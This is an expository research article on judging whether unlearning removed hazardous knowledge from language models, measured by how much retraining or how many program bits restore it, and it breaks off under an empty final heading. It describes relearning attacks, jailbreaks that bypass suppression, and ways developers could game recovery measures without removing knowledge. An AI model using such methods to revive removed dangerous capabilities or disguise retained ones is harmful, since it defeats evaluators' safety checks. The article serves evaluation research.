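# Measuring residual dangerous knowledge by the cost of recovering it

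## Why a model that fails the test may still hold the knowledge

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen body of knowledge. With large language models, the target is often hazardous knowledge, such as facts and methods that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. A model picks these up in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. It stores them in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually check unlearning by testing the model on hazardous knowledge. A drop to about the level of guessing suggests that the method worked, but the test measures only the model's output, and the weights may still hold knowledge that the output doesn't show. Some researchers therefore propose to measure what remains by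 how much effort it takes to restore the capability.

### Testing hazardous knowledge by proxy

A thorough public exam on weapons-making would show its readers what to study, so the standard public test asks about related knowledge instead. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), named for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy", contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, with about 1,270 on biosecurity, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of over $200,000, about knowledge that precedes, is close to or forms part of the dangerous kind. Researchers still use the benchmark for new unlearning methods, including *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026).

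Some evidence suggests that accuracy on the public questions is a reasonable proxy for hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these questions was close to accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. But a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

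A score can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They therefore built a stricter set of 868 questions by removing those that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

### Unlearning after training, filtering before it

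The most direct way to unlearn is to run training backwards. Training normally lowers the loss, a number that says how badly the model predicts a text. Gradient ascent raises the loss on a forget set, the texts or questions that represent the knowledge to be removed. To protect the model's other abilities, developers add ordinary training on a retain set of harmless text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the combined objective as

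loss = −(forget loss) + α × (retain loss),

where α sets how much weight the harmless text carries.

Other methods scramble activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with their benchmark, disturbs the activations in some layers when the text is hazardous and holds them steady when it is not. Circuit breaking, a similar method, trains small additions to the network until hazardous text produces activations at right angles to the original ones. Such methods do well on the usual tests. In their preprint, Li and colleagues describe an earlier version of RMU, called CUT, which lowered the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

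Developers can filter hazardous documents out of the training data before training a model from scratch, so that there should be little hazardous knowledge to suppress afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues compiled a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 biology documents and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. Their stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining collection. A milder version sent some of them to a small classifier, which decided which to keep. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, had far less hazardous knowledge of their own, but they could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. Applying this method to an existing model would require repeating pretraining.

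### Absent, suppressed, or hard to reach

When an unlearned model fails the test, the knowledge may be absent from its weights. Deeb and Roger define this absence precisely, using a question about the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. They compare the model with an imagined version of it, trained on texts from a world in which the founding year was 1949 and then unlearned in the same way. If unlearning removes the fact, the two sets of weights will not differ in any predictable way. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure, and I mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

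The knowledge may instead be present but suppressed, so that the right prompt would still elicit it. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, similarly get models to answer questions they would normally refuse. Deeb and Roger point out that RMU held up well against many automated attacks but failed against attacks that people wrote by hand.

The knowledge may also be present but hard to reach, so that a change to the weights would bring it out but none of the tester's prompts do. This case is easy to mistake for absence. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off a model's activations, and the probes did barely better than chance after unlearning. They also ran an automated attack for 2,500 steps without extracting an answer, though it had taken fewer than 50 steps on the original model. They read both results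 as signs that the knowledge was beyond recovery. But they tested the attack on only one prompt from each of two subjects, and Deeb and Roger object that linear probes are too weak to detect information that is stored in the weights but doesn't appear in the activations. Whether knowledge is classed as suppressed or inaccessible therefore depends partly on how hard the tester has tried to elicit it.

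When people can only send prompts to a company's servers, suppressing a model's dangerous knowledge well may protect nearly as well as removing it, especially since the company can also screen prompts and responses. But anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) through an online service face a milder form of the same problem. Protection against people who can train the model depends on whether they must teach it the subject or only recover knowledge it still holds. Experiments have repeatedly found that a few hundred training steps or fewer undo existing safeguards.

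*Deep Ignorance* opens with a passage from Jain and colleagues (2023), who argued that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's underlying capabilities unchanged and adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A little more fine-tuning can then cause a "revival" of those capabilities. In that case the extra training is elicitation, which brings out knowledge the model already holds, rather than teaching, which adds knowledge it lacks. A single training run can do both, because the texts that elicit knowledge may also contain it. If a model answers virology questions after 500 steps of training on virology papers, we can't tell from that result alone whether the training elicited the knowledge or taught it.

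Eliciting knowledge a model already has should take less effort than teaching it that knowledge from scratch. The recovery cost, which is the least effort found to restore a capability to a stated level, should therefore give some indication of what the model knew before recovery began. But the number is close to meaningless on its own. Deeb and Roger's main complaint about relearning time is that, without a reliable baseline, nobody can say whether recovery in a given number of steps means the information was hidden or gone.

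### Ebbinghaus and the savings ratio

Psychologists have faced the same problem with human memory. A person who cannot recite a poem may have lost it or may only be unable to recall it. In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Ebbinghaus described learning lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, relearning them later to the same standard, and calculating how much effort he had saved. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) gives the example of a list that takes 25 repetitions to learn at first and 20 a day later, a saving of 5 out of 25, or 20%. Ebbinghaus saved 58% after 19 minutes, about a third after a day and a fifth after a month.

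Some of Ebbinghaus's results bear directly on a model that fails its test. Lists that he had read only 8 or 16 times looked unfamiliar to him the next day, but he learned them faster than new ones. He took 1,167 seconds to learn a set of six lists he had read 8 times and 1,270 seconds to learn a set he had never seen, a saving of about 8% (times reprinted in Murre and Chessa, 2023, *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*).

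The figure of 1,270 seconds matters as much as the result. In these trials Ebbinghaus had often stopped the first study session before he knew the lists, so he had no full learning time to compare with. He took as his baseline the work needed for "a similar but entirely new series". Language models call for the same choice, since nobody can time how long pretraining took to instil one subject among thousands. The baseline has to be a never-taught reference, a comparable model trained without the hazardous material. This gives

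savings ratio = 1 − (recovery cost of the unlearned model ÷ recovery cost of the never-taught reference).

Suppose a reference model that was never taught the material needs 2,000 training steps to reach a target score, and the unlearned model needs 50. The savings ratio is 1 − 50/2,000, or 97.5%, so it would be hard to argue that unlearning removed much. If both models need 2,000 steps, savings are zero. If the unlearned model needs 3,000, savings are −50%. A negative figure probably means that unlearning made the model slower to train, as some methods are designed to do, since a model can't hold less than no knowledge.

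Neural networks show savings, meaning they relearn lost material faster than they would learn it from scratch, even when they forget it during ordinary training. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another. In one example, accuracy on the first language fell to 25.9%, compared with 25.4% on scrambled sound, so the model was getting almost nothing from the audio. Yet the models relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never heard it learned it.

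Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught invented facts to a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, then weakened them with further training. Restoring a fact took about 18% fewer updates than learning one the model had never seen. Control models that had seen the same names and answers, but not the facts linking them, learned them more slowly, which suggests that the faster relearning came from having learned the facts and not from familiar words. The model had only partly forgotten the facts, though, so this result is weaker evidence about knowledge that seems to be completely gone.

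### Four counts and four requirements

A tester can measure the cost of recovery in data, compute, trainable parameters or bits. Data means the examples or words of text that recovery requires. Compute is the amount of calculation, often given as training steps. The number of trainable parameters is the number of separate adjustments to the weights that the tester must be free to make. Bits measure the length of the shortest description of whatever the model still needs to do the task. These measures may disagree. For example, a model might recover from very few examples but need many passes over them.

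Any of the four can go into the savings ratio. To pass as a measure of what remains, the result should meet these requirements:

1. A model that was never taught the material shows zero savings.
2. The reading rises with the amount of knowledge stored.
3. The reading depends little on the tester's choices.
4. A developer cannot shift the reading while leaving the stored knowledge as it was.

The reference model always shows zero savings against itself, but another untaught model may show some if it has learned more about neighbouring subjects. Plantinga and colleagues found that models trained on English and then French had an advantage in distinguishing German sounds over models trained on French alone, though neither had been trained on German. A model trained on more general virology would presumably learn the hazardous part faster too. The reference therefore has to match the unlearned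 model in everything except the hazardous material. The filtered and unfiltered models of O'Brien and colleagues come fairly close, with the same architecture and the same amount of training text. But the filters erred on the side of removing too much, so the filtered models may also lack some harmless biology, which would inflate any savings measured against them.

Ebbinghaus had already asked whether savings rise in proportion to what is stored. Over a wide range, each extra reading of his six lists saved him about 12.7 seconds when he relearned them the next day, but the benefit shrank with many more readings. Murre and Chessa prove that if memory strength grows linearly with study time, savings equal the fraction of strength retained, whatever the initial level of learning. If growth is not linear, the sizes of different savings are not comparable, and 80% need not mean twice as much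 knowledge as 40%. Growth need not be linear in a neural network. In Zhou's experiment, the advantage of prior learning peaked at around the second update and had nearly disappeared by the sixteenth.

That curve also shows that the result can depend heavily on when the tester compares the models, since after sixteen updates there was almost no difference between them. Ebbinghaus required that changing a scale's conditions multiply all its readings by the same constant. In a retraining test, the conditions include the choice of texts, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the target score. There is no obvious reason why changing these would multiply the amount of retraining each model needs by the same constant. In psychology, savings proved unreliable when the target was one or two perfect recitations, and later researchers recommended stopping at 80% or 50% correct.

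A newer worry is that developers could game the measure. Ebbinghaus had no motive to make his own lists hard to relearn, but a developer who wants to show that unlearning worked has a strong reason to make the knowledge hard to recover. Deeb and Roger note that relearning time is a poor measure for methods that deliberately make fine-tuning slower or more difficult. Such methods can make recovery harder without removing the knowledge.

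## The ideal measure: the shortest program that restores the capability

If a developer can slow down fine-tuning without removing any knowledge, they can game a measure based on training effort. One way to avoid this is to count only the information that someone has to add to the model, regardless of how long recovery takes. If a few hundred bits bring back a large body of facts, the weights must already have held most of it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make this idea precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They wanted to settle a dispute about whether language models learn nearly all their knowledge in pretraining, with later training merely bringing it to the surface. They were not studying unlearning, but their definitions apply to unlearned models with little change.

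### Measuring a task in bits

A task T consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability for each input and a rule for grading outputs. With school maths problems, for example, the inputs are problems, the outputs are answers, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average grade. The complexity of the task at a target score d is

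C(T, d) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least d on T.

The program has to be self-contained, so a program for school maths problems must include everything it needs to read English. Conditional task complexity drops this requirement and lets the program use a model's weights, θ, for free:

C(T, d | θ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least d on T when it can use θ.

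The difference between the two is the information the model holds about the task:

I(T, d; θ) = C(T, d) − C(T, d | θ).

These definitions extend Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A million zeros have low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use. Task complexity equals Kolmogorov complexity when the task has no input and only one string counts as correct. Task complexity also covers tasks with endless possible questions and allows for imperfect scores.

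The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, since a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for another. This constant hardly matters when programs are millions of bits long, but it can obscure the difference between two programs of a few thousand bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python and don't count its libraries, so the length of a program is the size of its script plus any data or weights it loads. They point out that someone could abuse this rule by putting the solution in a library. A test for hazardous knowledge would have to exclude any library that contains the facts being tested.

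### How short the programs are

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for short ones in three ways. Some of their programs contain a prompt that goes in front of every question. Others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering. The rest contain an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained in advance and stored at 16 bits each. They compress the prompts and examples using the model itself, and estimate the compressed size from the model's loss. Prompts generally gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

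Some of the programs were very short. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. The Python script for the prompt methods takes up 3,704 bits, so if this program used a prompt, the prompt took only about 650 bits. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and even the longest did not do much better.

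Post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, made the programs shorter still. With only pretraining, the smaller Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score of 67.6%. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits barely changed the score. A copy of the model with random weights never scored above 1.1% with any program the researchers gave it.

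Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the post-training data included GSM8K training problems. Some of the drop in program length may therefore come from teaching the model new knowledge rather than surfacing knowledge it already had. Program length can't distinguish the two, because it only measures what a model still lacks.

### Comparing two models

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using I to judge the risk of releasing a model's weights. If I is low for a dangerous task, the release doesn't make that task easier. But they can't measure I, because calculating C(T, d) requires finding the shortest program that works without a pretrained model, and nobody has a good way to look for it.

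A high value of I would also be hard to interpret, because the measure counts hazardous knowledge together with everything else that helps on the task. A model that reads English well but knows no virology would still hold a great deal of information about a virology exam in this sense, because a program without the model would have to include the ability to read English.

Both problems largely go away when we compare an unlearned model with a never-taught reference. Leaving out the target score, which has to be the same for both models, the unlearned model holds this much more information about the task:

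I(T; unlearned) − I(T; reference)
= [C(T) − C(T | unlearned)] − [C(T) − C(T | reference)]
= C(T | reference) − C(T | unlearned).

C(T) cancels, so nobody has to estimate it. If the two models are equally good at English, that ability cancels too. The remainder is the number of bits the unlearned model saves on the task, and the savings ratio becomes 1 − C(T | unlearned) ÷ C(T | reference). Similarly, C(T | unlearned) − C(T | original) gives the information that unlearning removed from the original model.

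### Evidence against removal, but no proof of it

Any program that reaches the target score puts an upper bound on the conditional complexity, because the shortest program can't be longer than one that works. Finding a short program is evidence that knowledge remains, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, since a better search might have succeeded.

More computing power would not solve this problem. In principle, a tester could run every program up to some length for longer and longer, recording the shortest one that had worked so far. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, shows that this record eventually reaches the true value, but that there is no general way to tell when it has. Some shorter program may still be running and may yet print the right answer. There is also no general procedure that approaches the value from below.

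There is a similar limit on what can be proved. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. For any formal system of mathematics, there is a level of complexity, often no more than a few thousand bits, beyond which the system can't prove that any particular string is more complex, even though almost all strings are. Certifying that the knowledge has been removed would require this kind of proof, showing that no short program restores it.

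The bounds can be very loose in practice. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that performance on GSM8K levelled off only at a program length of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all the model's weights at 16 bits each. A program that long could contain a complete replacement for the model, so the bound gives almost no information about what the original weights contained.

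Comparing two models is even less reliable, because the result is a difference between two upper bounds. Suppose unlearning removed all the knowledge, so that the unlearned model and the reference both need 5,000 bits. If the tester's best programs are 6,000 bits for the unlearned model and 9,000 for the reference, the savings ratio is 33% when it should be zero. If the tester instead found only a long program for the unlearned model, the ratio could be negative even though a lot of knowledge remained. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, point out the same problem when researchers estimate mutual information as the difference between two quantities that they can only bound from above. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Searching equally hard on both models makes the comparison fairer but doesn't guarantee that it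 is accurate.

People who compress ordinary files accept this uncertainty. According to Vitányi, they assume that natural data contain no hidden mathematical constructs, such as the digits of π, which look patternless to a compressor although a short program can print them. Under that assumption, a good compressor should come close to the shortest description. The corresponding assumption for an unlearned model is that no one has stored the knowledge in a form that ordinary prompting and training would miss. That seems reasonable if the model forgot something by accident, but much less so if its developer set out to make retraining difficult.

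### Undoing the edit

One upper bound requires no search. The unlearned weights are just the original weights plus an edit, so a program can store the edit, subtract it and then do whatever works on the original model:

C(T | unlearned) ≤ C(T | original) + bits needed to store the edit + a little code.

Suppose a developer unlearns with adapters on 100 weight matrices, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and each adapter stores 16 numbers for every row and every column. The edit then contains about 13 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 210 million bits, or 26 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. A patch less than 0.2% of the model's size therefore restores everything the edit removed, whatever the unlearned model scores on a test.

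This bound is often too loose to be useful. Twenty-six megabytes could store several textbooks, so a program of that size could contain the hazardous facts instead of a patch. The patch bound is therefore most useful when the edit is very small or the body of knowledge is very large. Writing the patch also requires the original weights, which the developer has but an attacker may not.

A large edit doesn't show that the capability is hard to recover. It raises the upper limit on the length of the shortest program that restores the capability, but the actual length may be far below that limit. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the distance between the original and the unlearned weights predicts how well unlearning survives retraining. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between distance and the amount of forgotten material that came back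 was −0.36, where −1 would be perfect prediction. Without the models made with the paper's own method, it was only −0.10. Distance is not the same as the number of bits in the edit, since an enormous change to one weight moves a model a long way but takes very few bits to write down. But the paper's main objection applies to both measures, because random damage can also produce a large edit. A score for whether the edit had changed the weights that matter most for the forgotten material and spared the others predicted recovery much better, with a correlation of −0.78.

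### Counting arbitrary facts

For some kinds of knowledge, we can put a lower bound on what the reference model needs without searching for programs. Suppose a developer plants 1,000 invented facts in a model's training data, choosing each at random from 1,024 (2^10) equally likely possibilities. Each fact then holds 10 bits, and there are 2^10,000 possible answer keys.

The reference model never saw the facts. Its weights are fixed, so each program always produces the same answers with it and can match only one answer key. There are fewer than 2^1,001 programs of 1,000 bits or less, so together they can match less than one in 2^8,999 of the possible answer keys. By the same reasoning, the chance that some program shorter than 9,980 bits restores all the facts is less than one in a million. The reference model therefore almost certainly needs about 10,000 bits.

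Suppose a tester then finds a 1,000-bit program that restores every fact in the unlearned model. The other 9,000 bits or so must have come from the weights. If a shorter program exists, the weights held even more, so 9,000 bits is a lower bound. This estimate avoids the problem of subtracting one upper bound from another.

The argument also connects program length to Deeb and Roger's definition of removal as zero mutual information between the weights and the answers. The weights and the program together determine all 10,000 bits of the answers, but the program can account for only about 1,000. If such programs exist for typical draws of the facts, the mutual information must be at least about 9,000 bits.

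A program that restores only some of the facts is weaker evidence than its score might suggest. If it can get any 200 of the 1,000 facts wrong, a single set of answers would score at least 80% on a vast number of different answer keys. Counting those keys shows that the reference model needs a program of only about 7,280 bits to score 80%. If a 1,000-bit program gets the unlearned model to 80%, the weights therefore held at least 6,280 bits about the facts, which is 30% less than the same program would show with a perfect score.

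This argument is much weaker for multiple-choice tests. An answer to a four-option question holds at most 2 bits, so the answer key to WMDP's 3,668 questions holds at most 7,336 bits, less than a kilobyte. The Python script that Vergara-Browne and colleagues use for prompts is half that size. The information needed to reproduce the key is lower still, because test-takers can guess many of the answers from the way the options are written. Open-ended questions about facts with many possible answers would make a far more sensitive test.

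Unlike invented facts, real hazardous knowledge also isn't randomly generated. A model that knows general biology well can work out some of it and make good guesses at more, so the reference model needs fewer bits than a simple count of facts suggests. The tester then has to estimate how guessable the facts are, and the bound is only as good as that estimate.

### Why counting fails for skills

The counting argument works because arbitrary facts have no shorter description than a list of them. Skills often have a shorter one. For example, a short program can add any two numbers, although a table of all the answers would be infinite. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that reached superhuman strength without learning from any human games. It had only the rules and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe, so a trained AlphaZero network contains very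 little information when measured by program length.

Suppose a developer makes such a network unlearn its game. A short program can restore the skill by running the learning algorithm again, but the same program works just as well on a network that has never played. The shortest program that restores the skill is therefore short for both networks, and the difference in length must be small whether the unlearned network kept all of its skill or none of it. A tester who tried the program on the unlearned network first might wrongly conclude that the network had kept the skill.

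This also limits what we can infer from the GSM8K results. Although 4,358 bits raise a model to 72.2%, we can't infer how much mathematics its weights contained, because we don't know how short a program could do the same for a model that had never seen any. The closest reference is the copy of Olmo3-7B with random weights, but its 1.1% is only the best score the researchers managed to get from it, and it lacked English as well as mathematics.

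Dangerous capabilities involve both facts and skills. Someone trying to make a weapon might need particular measurements, which are largely arbitrary, and the ability to work out why a procedure failed, which may follow from general scientific training. A short program could be strong evidence that the measurements are still in the weights, but hardly any evidence that the ability to troubleshoot is still there.

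### Encrypted weights

Program length also leaves out computing time. Suppose a developer encrypts a model's weights with a secret 128-bit key and publishes only the encrypted file. Assume the cipher is ideal, so that no attack is faster than trying every key. (Real ciphers may fall short of this. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced finding weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.) To anyone without the key, the file looks like random noise, and no amount of fine-tuning would make it answer questions.

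Yet by the measure of program length, almost nothing has gone. A program that contains the key can decrypt the weights and use them as before, so

C(T | encrypted) ≤ C(T | original) + 128 + the decryption code.

The program doesn't need to contain the key, because it could try every possible key until the decrypted weights produced sensible text. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys, so at a billion billion keys per second the search would take up to 11 trillion years, but the shortest-program definition puts no limit on running time. Deeb and Roger's definition gives the same result. Encrypting with a 128-bit key can hide at most 128 bits of mutual information, so if the original weights held 10,000 bits about the answers, the encrypted file holds at least 9,872.

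Researchers have long known that information theory has this limitation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them.

In one respect the blind spot is an advantage. Encryption adds only 128 bits and some code to the exact conditional complexity, so a developer can barely change it by hiding knowledge this way. But any estimate of it is easy to game, because testers have only the shortest program they have managed to find. Without the key, that program would probably have to contain all the facts itself, so the encrypted file would look just like a model that had never learned them.

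The measure also leaves out the work of finding the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their maths adapters on up to 395,000 examples, but those examples add nothing to the length of a program that contains an adapter. An attacker would have to do that work or get the finished program from someone who already had. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, treat whether a short program exists and how hard it is to find as separate questions, and much of modern cryptography depends on such programs existing but being hard to find.

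### Charging for time

In 1984 the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a version of Kolmogorov complexity that takes running time into account. It adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the program. Applied to tasks, it becomes

Ct(T, d | θ) is the smallest sum of program length and log₂ of running time among programs that score at least d on T when they can use θ.

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the measure. Leaving out the key therefore doesn't lower the total, because a program that tries all 2^128 keys is 128 bits shorter but adds 128 bits for running time. Encryption adds about 128 bits whether the program includes the key or searches for it.

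This only partly fixes the problem, because 128 bits is still very little compared with the 10,000 bits of facts in the earlier example. The penalty for time is generally small, and even a trillion trillion steps add only 80 bits. Finzi and colleagues raise the same objection. Levin's measure gives a low value to the output of a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a small secret seed into a long random-looking string, even though no one without the seed could predict that string in any reasonable time. A fixed limit on running time doesn't help either, because it rules out the program that tries every key but not the faster program that contains the key. Finzi and colleagues instead propose treating the seed as unknown and measuring how unpredictable the output is to an observer with limited computing power. By this measure, the output's value is close to the maximum.

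Levin's measure makes more sense as the logarithm of a search time than as an amount of information. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) describes how a blind search through short programs, each run for a suitable number of steps, finds a solution in roughly 2 to the power of its Levin complexity steps. On that reading, an extra 128 bits multiplies the search time by 2^128, which is an enormous obstacle. But blind search is usually a very inefficient way to find a program. It would need more than 2^4,000 steps to find the one that raised OLMo3-32B to 72.2%, yet Vergara-Browne and colleagues found it with standard methods and a modest range of settings.

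## Counting the steps, examples and compute needed to relearn

Program length doesn't measure the work of finding the program and running it. Relearning tests measure that work directly. The tester trains the unlearned model further until the lost capability returns, and records how much training it took.

### Taking a reading

The tester first picks a target score, such as 60% on a test where the original model scored 65% and the unlearned model scores 28%. The tester then chooses the retraining texts, the optimiser (the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights), the learning rate, and a limit on the amount of training. During training, the tester scores the model at intervals and plots the results to find how much training it needs to reach the target. The tester then does the same with a reference model that was never taught the material, and divides one amount of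 training by the other.

Suppose the unlearned model scores 52% after 40 steps and 63% after 50. A straight line between the two points crosses 60% at about step 47. If the reference is still at 45% when the budget of 2,000 steps runs out, it would need more than 2,000 steps to reach 60%, so the savings ratio is above 97%. If neither model reaches 60% within the budget, the test gives no ratio.

Relearning curves are noisy, so a model may cross the target by chance and then drop back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) smooths its curves on hazardous-knowledge questions by averaging over ten epochs (passes through the retraining data). It also uses the probability the model gives to the correct option, which captures partial changes that counting correct answers would miss. But it reports the highest point on the smoothed curve, because some runs continue past their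 peak, so the reported result shows how much knowledge returned but not how quickly.

### Relearn time and the anamnesis index

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, tested image classifiers by their relearn time, the number of epochs a network needed before its loss on the forgotten images fell to a fixed threshold. This caught failures that an ordinary test missed. When they raised the loss on one person's photographs, the network misclassified all of them, just like a network that had never seen that person. But networks treated this way relearned the forgotten images very quickly.

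These networks were small enough to retrain from scratch without the forgotten images, so Golatkar and colleagues had a reference network that had never seen them. When they removed 100 images of one category from a set of everyday photographs, the reference still classified about 81% of those images correctly, because it had learned the category from other pictures. The relearning target therefore has to be higher than the reference's starting score. Otherwise the reference needs no relearning to reach it, and the ratio has no meaning.

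Later researchers often counted the epochs until a model regained its original accuracy. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the trouble with this: a model can win back most of its accuracy almost at once and then take very long over the rest. The anamnesis index (from the Greek for "recollection") deals with it by accepting a near miss:

AIN = r(unlearned model, α) ÷ r(never-taught reference, α),

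where r(M, α) is the number of training steps that model M needs to come within α% of the original model's accuracy. If we measure recovery cost in these steps, the savings ratio is simply 1 − AIN. An index near 1 means the unlearned model was as slow as one that never had the knowledge, and an index near 0 means it kept a good deal. Values well above 1 correspond to negative savings. The index's inventors suspected that in such cases unlearning had changed the weights so much that an outsider could detect it.

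They suggested a margin of 5–10%. A very narrow margin makes the result unstable, while a very wide one lets both models reach the target almost immediately, which pushes the index towards 1 whatever the unlearned model has kept. They also got some absurdly high values on easy image sets, where the reference model reached the target within a single epoch, so the denominator was tiny.

The choice of accuracy threshold can change which model appears to relearn faster. Suppose an unlearned model reaches 80% accuracy after 20 steps and 90% after 600, while the reference model takes 400 and 500 steps. The savings ratio is 95% at the 80% threshold and −20% at the 90% threshold. Publishing the full relearning curves avoids having to choose a threshold. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) does this, comparing accuracy after every epoch with that of a retrained network.

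### The area under the curve

Another way to avoid a threshold is to add up the errors a model makes on its way back. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, define

RCD = ∫₀^∞ [error after relearning for time t − error when relearning is complete] dt.

In practice, the score is the error summed over a limited number of epochs. Two models that reach the target at the same time can therefore get different scores if one came close much earlier.

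In one comparison, they retrained image classifiers for 100 epochs and summed, over the epochs, the share of forgotten images that each got wrong. A network trained from scratch without those images scored 44.91, meaning it was wrong about 45% of the time on average. A network that had unlearned by training on random labels scored 30.82. SCRUB, a method that pushes the network's predictions on the forgotten images away from the original ones, scored 8.37, and a network fine-tuned only on the remaining images scored 4.32. If we treat this sum as the recovery cost, the savings relative to the network trained from scratch are 31%, 81% and 90%.

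The area depends on where a model starts as well as on how fast it learns. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) takes the starting point out by rescaling each curve:

yₜ = (pₜ − p₀) ÷ (p_original − p₀).

Here pₜ is the probability the model gives to the forgotten answers at check t, p₀ is that probability before relearning, and p_original is that probability before unlearning. A result of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The checks come after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and every interval counts equally, so the first step has as much weight as the last 32. This weighting is reasonable for someone worried about quick recovery, but evenly spaced checks could rank the same models differently.

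Tran and Woo also prove an upper limit on their measure for gradient descent, the simplest optimiser:

RCD ≤ κ × (loss of the unlearned model − lowest possible loss).

The condition number, κ, is the loss surface's curvature in its steepest direction divided by its curvature in its shallowest. Gradient descent is slow when κ is high, because steps small enough for the steep direction make little progress in the shallow one. In the proof, the step size is one over the steepest curvature, so each step removes at least 1/κ of the remaining gap. The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t/κ). The area under that curve is κ, so the delay is at most κ times the starting gap, or 200 when κ = 100 and the starting gap is 2.

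The proof assumes that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), that relearning always reaches the bottom, and that κ never rises along the way. A deep network's loss isn't convex, and wherever it is flat in some direction, κ is infinite and the bound is useless. Even if every assumption held, the theorem would only limit how slowly a model can relearn. To show that knowledge is gone, a developer needs a limit on how quickly the model can relearn it, and the theorem's lower bound is zero.

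Worse, κ can change while the knowledge stays the same. Suppose a model's loss depends equally on two numbers, so that κ = 1 and a single step of gradient descent corrects both. If the developer rewrites the model to store ten times the second number and divide by ten whenever it uses it, the model gives exactly the same answers, but κ rises to 100 and gradient descent needs about 230 steps to remove 90% of the error in the second number. The developer has changed the measurement without changing what the model knows, which violates the fourth requirement for a good measure.

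Tran and Woo built an unlearning method to lengthen the delay before a model relearns. At each step, it raises the loss on the forgotten data and blends a very small amount of random noise into the weights, which should raise κ, while ordinary training preserves everything else. When they used it to remove a random 30% of the training images from image classifiers, accuracy and resistance to a privacy attack ended up closer to those of a retrained network than with any of the four rival methods, and the model was slow to relearn.

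The method did not lengthen the delay for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which was retrained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Adding both parts of the method to one existing unlearning technique shortened the delay from 538 to 517, and adding them to another shortened it from 530 to 507 (the scale differs from the one for classifiers). The share of nude images fell from 41% to 33% with the first technique and from 50% to 25% with the second. The models therefore looked safer on the output test but were slightly easier to retrain. Since anyone who downloads a model can choose their own optimiser, a delay that depends on plain gradient descent is weak evidence of removal.

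### Steps, examples, tokens and compute

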